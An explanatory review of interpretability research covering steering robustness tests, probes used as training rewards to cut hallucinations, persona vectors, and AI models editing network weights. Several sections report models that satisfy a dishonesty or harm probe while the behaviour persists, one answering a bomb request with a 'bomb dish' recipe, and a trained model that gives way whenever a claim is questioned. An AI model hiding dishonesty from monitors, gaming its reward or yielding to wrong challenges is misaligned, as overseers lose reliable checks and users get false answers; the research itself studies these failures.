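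The balanced set can't show whether SHIFT removed gender or only gendered words, because most biographies contain pronouns. A further test could remove pronouns and honorifics from the test biographies but leave first names, or details such as attending a women's college. If the original classifier still relies on gender in these biographies and the edited one doesn't, that supports the broader interpretation that SHIFT removed gender. If the original classifier no longer relies on gender, the test can't distinguish the two interpretations, because the edit has nothing to fix.

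A shift can also be too severe to be informative. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on prompts that assigned the model a role, used a different template or encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. In one test on invented facts, inference-time intervention raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average probability of the desired answer from 0.59 to 0.83. The steered average was 0.68 with an added role and 0.48 with Base64, about the same as guessing between two answers. The drop with an added role is informative because the model could still understand the question, but the Base64 result may mean only that a small model can't read Base64.

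Ding and colleagues' robustness score divides the steered model's probability on changed prompts by its probability on ordinary ones. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B had a probability of 0.51 both on ordinary prompts and with Base64, so its robustness score was perfect even though 0.51 is little better than a guess. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts would show how much of the edit's effect remained.

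### Looking at the held-out set too often

A shifted test set loses its independence if researchers use it to make choices. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the model would mention the hint. They then steered the model at the layer where the probe scored highest on the test questions. They acknowledge that this makes the reported probe scores too optimistic.

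Choosing the layer with the best probe score could inflate that score considerably. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random response that mentions the hint above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. With about 137 test questions split evenly between the two kinds of response, a useless probe's score has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Gemma-3 12B has 48 layers, and the best of 48 independent useless probes would score about 0.61 on average. Its best probes for the four hints on GPQA scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so luck would add less than this in practice, but these scores are weak evidence that the activations predict whether a response mentions the hint. The steering results are less affected because the researchers did not choose the layer by how well steering worked.

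Karvonen and colleagues' highest accuracies also involve selection, since they are the best from any of the autoencoders the team tried. The score takes only seconds to compute, and the team recommends it for monitoring autoencoders during training. That use is reasonable, but a developer who keeps adjusting an autoencoder to raise the score can't treat the final score as an independent result.

Repeatedly checking SHIFT edits against the balanced labels would risk fitting them to chance, and would also give the researcher exactly the information the method is supposed to do without. If a researcher restored each feature whose removal lowered balanced accuracy, they would gradually come to rely on the labels instead of their own judgment. Using more biographies would reduce the noise but would not solve this problem. Testing on new biographies of professors and nurses could confirm the improved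 accuracy, but it would not test whether anyone had interpreted the features correctly.

Ding and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing the steering strength on separate calibration data and keeping it fixed for every later test. Someone testing SHIFT could likewise develop the procedure on professors and nurses, write down the rules for judging features, and only then try it on a pair of professions with a different misleading cue. If the researcher changes the rules after a disappointing result, the next test needs another cue.

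## Rewarding a model with its own probes

A test set gradually loses its independence when researchers use it to make choices. A probe can lose its independence much faster, because developers can train a model directly on the probe's score. Suppose a probe detects dishonesty from a model's activations, and training rewards the model for a low score. Training might make the model more honest, or it might change how the model represents dishonesty so that the probe misses it and the model still lies. The score falls either way, so a low score is no longer evidence of honesty.

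In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as rewards in a way meant to avoid this problem. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a language model presents as fact. They interpreted a model's activations as carrying information about which of its claims are doubtful, even when it states them confidently. They then edited Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter model, by training it to correct or withdraw such claims.

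### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The prompts ask for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and a typical answer contains about 64 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, checked about five million of Gemma's claims with web search and found 23% of them unsupported. Prasad and colleagues then told Gemma that a grader had flagged each unsupported claim, and Gemma had to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemini graded 15% of the corrections as successful, compared with 69% of the retractions. Retractions are easier because the model doesn't have to supply the right answer.

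The researchers trained four probes to imitate Gemini's labels using only Gemma's activations.

1. The localisation probe marks the words that make up each claim.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If this is at least 0.7, the model has to reconsider the claim.
3. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
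4. The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.

The correction and retraction probes supply the reward. A copy of the original Gemma also checks that each reply is readable and specific, which the probes don't measure. In one answer, the model cited a 1984 book by Leslie Valiant called *Machine learning*. The trained model then added that it knew of no such book, and that Valiant's main contributions were in research papers. Gemini graded this as a successful correction.

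Gemini could have supplied the rewards itself, but its search fees for the first 300 training steps would have come to about $344,000. Running the probes and the other reward checks cost about $3,800.

### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. If it began to represent false claims differently but wrote the same text, its reward would not change, because the frozen copy's activations on that text would be the same.

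Even with a frozen copy, the model could exploit the reward by learning wording that the probes on the copy wrongly score as a good correction. Detecting this requires grading the replies without the probes, which Gemini did by reading them and searching the web. By Gemini's grades, the model fixed or retracted 17% of correctly flagged errors before training and 52% after, so the replies improved by the standard that the probes had been trained to imitate.

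The reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. When they chose the best of 32 replies, about 55% of their choices succeeded, whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's article about the paper, concludes that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't support that comparison, because using the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. It shows that the probes could still read the representations when there was no reward for changing them.

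### What makes up the 58%

Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 held-out prompts, measured on the trained model with the probes running while it writes. The model drafts 32 replies to each flagged claim, and the probes choose one to insert into the answer. The table gives the average number of hallucinations per answer over three runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Hallucinations per answer | Untrained model | Trained model |
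|---|---|---|
| With no corrections in the text | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| After subtracting errors that the model resolved and adding correct claims that it gave up | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Total reduction from 17.5 | 31% | 58% |

Therefore, 10 percentage points of the trained model's 58% come from the model itself, 35 from the effect of corrections on the rest of the answer, and 13 from corrections and retractions that resolve errors. The untrained model drafted only one reply per claim, but this hardly affects the comparison, since the trained model still reached 57% with one.

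The largest part depends only partly on training. Once a correction appears in an answer, the model makes fewer false claims afterwards, perhaps because it avoids building on the error or becomes more cautious. For this reason, the untrained model made about a quarter fewer false claims, although only about a fifth of its replies to real errors succeeded. Goodfire acknowledges that some of the benefit comes from inserting corrections, whatever their quality.

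Monitoring without training thus achieved 31 of the 58 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded replies, without the reward probes, reached 39% with the same monitoring, though Prasad and colleagues ran that test only once. Training with rewards probably accounts for most of the remaining 19 points.

The 10 points from the model itself are the clearest evidence that the edit changed its ordinary behaviour. Someone using the trained model without the probes would get this reduction, not 58%. The reward probes had scored only corrections and retractions, so the improvement spread to text that had never been rewarded. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve simply by saying less. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce this improvement.

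### The same grader for training and testing

The final test used new questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it with the same prompts it had used to label the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction".

The final test can reveal a model that exploits differences between the probes and Gemini, because Gemini grades the text without them, but it can't reveal one that exploits Gemini's own mistakes. If Gemini grades vague statements too leniently, the probes will have learned to reward vagueness, and Gemini will grade it well again in the test. In one answer, the model had invented a 2010 study of cancer cells. It replaced the citation with a general statement about "numerous studies", and Gemini graded this as fixed, which is defensible, although the reader still has no source to check.

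Prasad and colleagues made other checks, but none fully replaces a second grader. They checked over 500 random examples of Gemini's labels and grades by hand, repeating the web searches. This is their best evidence that Gemini's judgments were sound, but they report no rate of agreement. They also ran standard benchmarks with answer keys, which test for side effects but don't measure hallucinations in long answers. Scores changed little, apart from a fall on MMLU from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a blind comparison of complete answers, Gemini was again the judge and preferred the trained model 50.9% of the time.

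The 58% was therefore measured on held-out prompts, but not by an independent grader. Human fact-checkers could check a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them. A model from another company, with its own grading prompts, would be a cheaper second grader, though it might share some of Gemini's mistakes.

### Giving up correct claims

The detailed results also raise a doubt about what the model learned. When the monitor wrongly flagged a correct claim, the untrained model kept the claim 37% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. In one answer, the trained model described an imaginary contract dispute over a statue and then, after a false alarm, said that no known sculptor of that name had made such a statue.

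The reward explains this behaviour, because the model never earned any for maintaining a claim. Prasad and colleagues describe the training as teaching the model to correct itself when it is uncertain. The results also fit the simpler lesson of giving way whenever someone questions a claim. The 58% already counts the correct claims that the model gave up, which averaged less than one per answer because about 85% of the flags were right. But the model might also give way to a user who wrongly challenges it. An experimenter could test this by flagging correct claims at random and counting how many the model defends.

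In about 3% of answers, mistaken corrections derailed the text. In one answer, the model discussed a real Supreme Court case, wrote that it didn't know of the case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

A similar doubt applies to the claim that Gemma's activations hold judgments it can't put into words. For each flagged error, Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 replies from the untrained model. The replies chosen by the probes succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% for those chosen using Gemma's ratings in words. But the reward probes had learned from over 600,000 of Gemini's grades, while Gemma's ratings had used none. Training Gemma to give the same grades in words would be a fairer comparison.

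### Adding a bad trait during training

Developers can also use an interpretation during training without rewarding the model for its score. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), an automated procedure starts from a description of a trait such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate, and generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The difference between the model's activations in the two kinds of response gives a steering vector for the trait.

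The researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data that tends to cause bad traits, for example data containing wrong answers to mathematics questions. Subtracting the trait's vector after training reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during training worked better, limiting the trait with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplies the personality change that the data would otherwise cause, training builds less of that change into the weights.

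This method gives the model no reward for hiding a trait from the vector. The researchers also measured how strongly the trait appeared in the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than a low reading on the vector would be. But the trait scores alone can't confirm the vaccine explanation. As with concept ablation fine-tuning, the model may have learned less from the data overall, and a stable MMLU score doesn't rule this out.

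In another experiment, the researchers tested the interpretation more directly by using the vectors to predict which real conversations would strengthen a trait if a model trained on them. Training on those conversations produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and conversations with low predicted effects usually produced less. The predictions could easily have been wrong, because the researchers made them before training.

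### Keeping a detector out of training

In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Critics of the practice want to keep interpretability as a final check on models that have learned to look well behaved. If developers also train on it, they may lose the check without fixing the behaviour.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that whether internal signals are more fragile than outputs is an empirical question. Nanda expects training to make whichever change is easiest, so fooling the probe only has to be harder than changing the behaviour. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final check.

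A commenter objected that training on a model's activations differs from training on its outputs. Developers who train on outputs can still look for hidden problems in the activations, but if they train on the activations and the problem seems to disappear, they may have nothing further to examine. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, which would put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and that training against one might leave others intact.

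In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls this "a real tension" and suggests using techniques that take little compute during training and reserving different, more thorough ones for testing. But the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one could defeat the others.

Recent experiments suggest that whether a probe remains useful depends on the training method. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the original probe remained useful after training on preferences between pairs of answers, but not after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. New probes could still detect toxicity after either method.

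*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes refitted after every update. Both read the model being trained, unlike Goodfire's reward probes. Models trained against a fixed probe learned to satisfy it, but the harmful behaviour persisted. Training against refitted probes did change behaviour. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

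This test is more independent than Goodfire's, because the MASK questions and the judge, a DeepSeek model, had no part in training the probes. However, the researchers chose the best saved versions of the model by their scores on the same 100 questions, so 0.75 is probably a little high, though luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The harmfulness results show why a model can score better without behaving as intended. The models almost never refused harmful requests outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and many other responses were disrupted text. The probes penalised harmful content but didn't specify what a good answer would be.

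New probes distinguished honest from dishonest texts almost as well after training as before, although Nanda had expected that regularly refitting probes would eventually make a model hard to probe. But the main test of those probes used labelled texts like the ones from training, whereas an auditor needs to catch the lies that the trained model still tells. Stronger or longer training might also give a different result.

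A reward built from internal features can also rise without any benefit. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of simulated robots, used sparse autoencoder features associated with success to choose between possible actions. The chosen actions had much higher feature-based rewards than randomly chosen ones, but they didn't make the robot more successful. Task success is a useful check because the simulator measures it without using the features.

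Goodfire kept its classification probe partly out of training. The probe selected the claims that the model had to reconsider, but its score was never part of the reward. It detected 62% of hallucinations in the untrained model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. This is some evidence that training didn't make the probe less effective, although Gemini again labeled which claims were hallucinations.

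## An AI-written weight edit that raised a small model's maths score

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit made without the millions of graded claims or the training run that Goodfire used to change Gemma's behaviour. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics by changing its weights. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

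Their post of 2 November 2026 describes eight experiments in what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model works out what a network's weights compute, or should compute, and changes them without a training loop. In other experiments, Astra named the games that small networks had learned to play, and wrote game-playing networks from scratch. The researchers conclude that language models can "natively" read and write weights. They predict that models that "deliberately reason about their weights" will soon do the work of optimisers such as Adam, a standard training algorithm.

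Their explanation of the maths result is more modest. In its thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons in writing before it answers, but it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a fault noted in its documentation. Astra's edit stops many of these loops.

### A direction that marks loops

Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and could run the model 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts of its choice. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's work from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The loop direction *u* is a steering vector, calculated as the difference between the average residual streams of the looping and productive texts, scaled to length 1.

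Astra then edited the matrices that produce the MLP's output in layers 15 and 19. Column *w*ⱼ of such a matrix is the vector that neuron *j* adds to the residual stream when it is active. The edit is

*w*ⱼ new = *w*ⱼ − α(*u*·*w*ⱼ)*u*

If a column adds 0.2 along *u*, setting α = 1 reduces that to 0, and setting α = 6 changes it to −1.0, so the neuron now counteracts the loop. Astra chose α and the columns by trial and error.

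| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns per layer that wrote most along *u* in loops, α = 6 | 55% |

The practice problems came from training sets, so MATH-500 was a held-out test. A single random direction is a weak control, but later measurements support this account of the edit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that the edited neurons had written 40–56% more along *u* in looping texts than in finished ones. At layer 15, the edit cut the cosine similarity between the residual stream and *u* on looping texts from 0.214 to 0.065.

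### Finished answers and right answers

The researchers also measured how often answers hit the 32,768-token limit, and tested the model on GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). Each edited-model column below comes from a separate attempt by Astra, with a different number of model runs.

| Measure | Unedited | 10 runs | 25 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 12.3% | 14.1% | 48.1% |
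| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 49.0% | 39.9% | 62.3% |

After the best edit, the share of MATH-500 answers that finished had risen by 59.9 points, from 7.0% to 66.9%, while accuracy had risen by 40.2. The extra finished answers could therefore account for the whole gain without any improvement in mathematical skill, if about two-thirds of them were right. The weaker edits fit this explanation, since they raised both figures only slightly. (Accuracy can exceed the share of finished answers because the score also counts a right answer in an unfinished response.)

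The unedited model almost never finished in thinking mode, so its score of 7.9% was a poor measure of how well it could reason. When Syed turned thinking mode off, the same model scored 41.0%. It could evidently solve many of these problems already, and most of the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% recovered an ability that the loops had hidden.

Some of the gain may still be new. In Syed's run of Astra's edit, 67.8% of answers finished and 76.8% of those were right, so 52.1% of all answers were finished and right, 11 points above the score with thinking off. Syed suggests that the edit may improve the model's reasoning, but the gain may arise just because long reasoning helps once it can finish. With thinking off, the edited model scored 37.2%, so the edit did not improve its mathematics in general.

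The rise in the IFEval score also suggests that the edit repaired a general fault, because following instructions has little to do with mathematics. But the two scores did not always rise together. Astra's 10-run edit more than doubled the IFEval score while most maths answers still hit the limit.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and found a possible reason. Part of Claude's edit rescaled the model's final normalisation step, which makes the choice of each token more random, as a higher temperature would. This part alone produced nearly all of Claude's gain on IFEval but raised MATH-500 only to about 21–22%. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 without any edit had already given 19.6% on MATH-500, so changing a sampling setting can produce some of the gain.

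### Other edits that stop the loops

Barry noticed that most of Astra's search was unnecessary. Every edited column changes by a multiple of *u*, so the edit consists of *u* and one number *v*ⱼ for each column. At a token where the neurons have activations *h*, it adds (*v*·*h*)*u* to the residual stream. The best *v* pushes hard against *u* in loops and does almost nothing elsewhere. Both requirements are linear in *v*, so a standard linear program can find it:

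minimise Σ|*v*ⱼ|, with *v*·*h* ≤ −δ at looping tokens and |*v*·*h*| ≤ ε at productive ones

No *v* meets every condition, so the program penalises violations. Minimising the sum sets most of the *v*ⱼ to zero, which also determines which columns to edit. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing columns, while Barry's program only had to be solved a couple of times, at about a minute each, and changed an eighth as many weights.

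The expression (*v*·*h*)*u* also describes a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, so in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) classify Astra's edit as activation steering. They improved the edit by training the part that sets the strength while keeping the direction fixed. They also credit Astra with a good choice of texts, because the ones it invented gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real output did.

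Other edits work in different places. Claude's edit acted only at the output, where it also changed the logits of "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Syed trained the model on its own correct answers with ordinary gradient descent, updating only the weights with the largest gradients, which were mostly in the first three layers. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra searched three more times and edited layer 23 each time. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B edited its own weights, and a fixed procedure kept the changes that raised its practice score.

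| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | What changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's, as first reported | 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 48.1% |
| Barry, with Astra's direction | 16,291 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 51.7% |
| Barry, with a direction from a simple repetition detector | 16,271 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 47.8% |
| Kundu, by Claude | Final normalisation and the logits of two tokens | 58.1% |
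| Syed, by gradient descent | 1,398 weights, mostly in layers 0–2 | 47.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, best of Astra's three searches | 1,023 weights in layer 23 | 37.8% |
| Ling and colleagues, by Qwen itself | 16 weights in layer 0 | 24.2% |

The unedited model scored between 6.7% and 8.4% in these studies. Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because Astra's original edit scored from 48.1% to 55.7% when different people tested it.

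As with edited facts, success in layers 15 and 19 is no evidence that the loops arise there. Nor is success in pushing against the direction *u* evidence that *u* causes them. Syed's edit left the residual stream's similarity to *u* almost unchanged on looping texts (0.206, against 0.214 without the edit), so pushing against *u* is not the only way to stop the loops. A version of Syed's edit restricted to four columns acted much like a constant steering vector. On 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model raised its score from 11.5% to 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the weight edit.

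Qwen's edits to its own weights show that an edit's success can be weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it. In one case, Qwen multiplied some weights by about −1.98 and explained that it was undoing an earlier multiplication by that number. The edit did the opposite of what the explanation described, yet it helped raise the GSM8K score from 11.8% to 61.0%. Another explanation consisted only of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11," which does not describe an edit.

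Random edits also help a little, but far less than Astra's. Ling and colleagues tried 352 single random edits for each benchmark, and the best for MATH-500 scored 14.0%, compared with 49.5% for Astra's edit in the same tests. Syed found that training 1,398 randomly chosen weights had almost no effect, but training 139,750 random weights worked about as well as training deliberately chosen ones. Even an edit of 0.016% of the weights is large enough that the choice of weights matters little if gradient descent sets their values.

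### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

As a control, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Only 8.5% of its answers reached its length limit. Its MATH-500 score was 6.8% before editing and between 7.0% and 7.7% after four separate attempts. Claude's edits didn't help Gemma either. Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle that hid an ability, but could not add an ability the model lacked.

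This supports their account of the Qwen result, but it is weak evidence of a general limit. Gemma 3 270M is so tiny that a small edit might not improve its mathematics even if gradient descent chose the values. The larger Qwen3.5-9B already scores 97.7% on MATH-500, which leaves little room for improvement. Hu and colleagues report that one of Astra's edits raised its score on practice problems by 29.7 points but lowered its MATH-500 score by 0.35. Astra kept the original weights, as it did in six of their 16 searches.

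In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) tested the limit on tasks where models fail in other ways. They used Claude to edit how Qwen3.5-0.8B reads images. On English handwriting, the rate of wrong words fell from 35% to 20%, mainly because the edited model put a space before punctuation, as the reference transcripts do. On Arabic handwriting, which the model reads poorly, one edit made its output more consistent, but none taught it to read the script.

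Their visual maths task shows how an edit that targets the score can go wrong. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds reached that limit, so Claude made the model more concise. Accuracy rose by about 4 points on practice problems that Claude had set aside, but fell from 24.8% to 17.1% on a different set because the shorter replies left out reasoning that harder questions need.

Some edits do more than remove a fault. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon edited larger Qwen models to perform tasks without the examples they normally need in the prompt. In the runs that finished, average accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 14.4% for the unedited models without examples and 88.5% with sixteen examples. The models could already do these tasks when given examples, so the edits made an existing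 ability available by default. With one unfinished edit, a model scored 99% on the task, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 4.8 to over 10,000.

Astra's game-playing networks are the clearest case of adding an ability, since their weights all started at zero. Its Breakout network scored 517 points, while the researchers' own trained network scored 25. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra had designed a program, such as one that moves the paddle to where the ball will land, and then translated it into weights. Astra had no comparable program for mathematical reasoning.

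### What "native" means

Both sides agree that the maths gain is real and that stopping the loops explains most or all of it. They disagree about whether Astra edited the weights "natively". Honnibal (2026) objects in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the post combines two skills. In three of the eight experiments, Astra read raw weights as text, without tools, in networks of at most 172,000 weights. To edit Qwen, it wrote Python and ran the model repeatedly. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. Wang and colleagues add that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem.

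In the researchers' defence, their definition excludes training loops but allows code and runs of the model, so the edit to Qwen satisfies it. Astra itself chose the layers, the texts and the strength. In one tool-free experiment, Astra repaired a driving network that had always failed, and the edited network succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. According to Maier, the researchers released the complete logs of every reported experiment, which allowed critics to work out how the edit to Qwen was made.

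Calling the edit steering doesn't settle the dispute, because an edit can be both steering and a change to the weights. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that changes to weights and changes to activations are equivalent to a first approximation. *Steer2Edit* describes another method for turning steering vectors into weight edits. The more important question is whether Astra's reading of the weights contributed something that a standard method would have missed. Barry's second linear program suggests that it contributed little to the choice of direction and columns, since no language model was involved in choosing either. But Barry reused Astra's layers and already knew that loops were the problem, so the diagnosis may have been Astra's more important contribution.

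Four comparisons would go a long way towards settling these questions.

1. Sample the unedited model until it has finished several answers to each of many problems, and compare them with the edited model's finished answers to the same problems. If the edited model is right no more often, the edit stopped the loops without improving the reasoning.
2. Compare the edit with the best sampling settings, and with a rule that interrupts a loop and asks for an answer, at several token limits. Syed's results show why the limit matters: among answers finished within 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit got 39.5% of the problems right and Astra's got 6.7%.
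3. Repeat the search several times with a prompt that doesn't mention loops, sometimes letting Astra see only activations and outputs, and give human researchers the same budget. If hiding the weights makes no difference, reading them was not what made the edit work. Repetition is important because Astra's three later searches gained 29, 5 and 27 points.
4. Train an equal number of Gemma's weights by gradient descent on the same practice problems. If training raises the score where Astra's edits did not, the limit lies in this way of writing weights. If training fails too, the Gemma result says little about whether an edit can add an ability.
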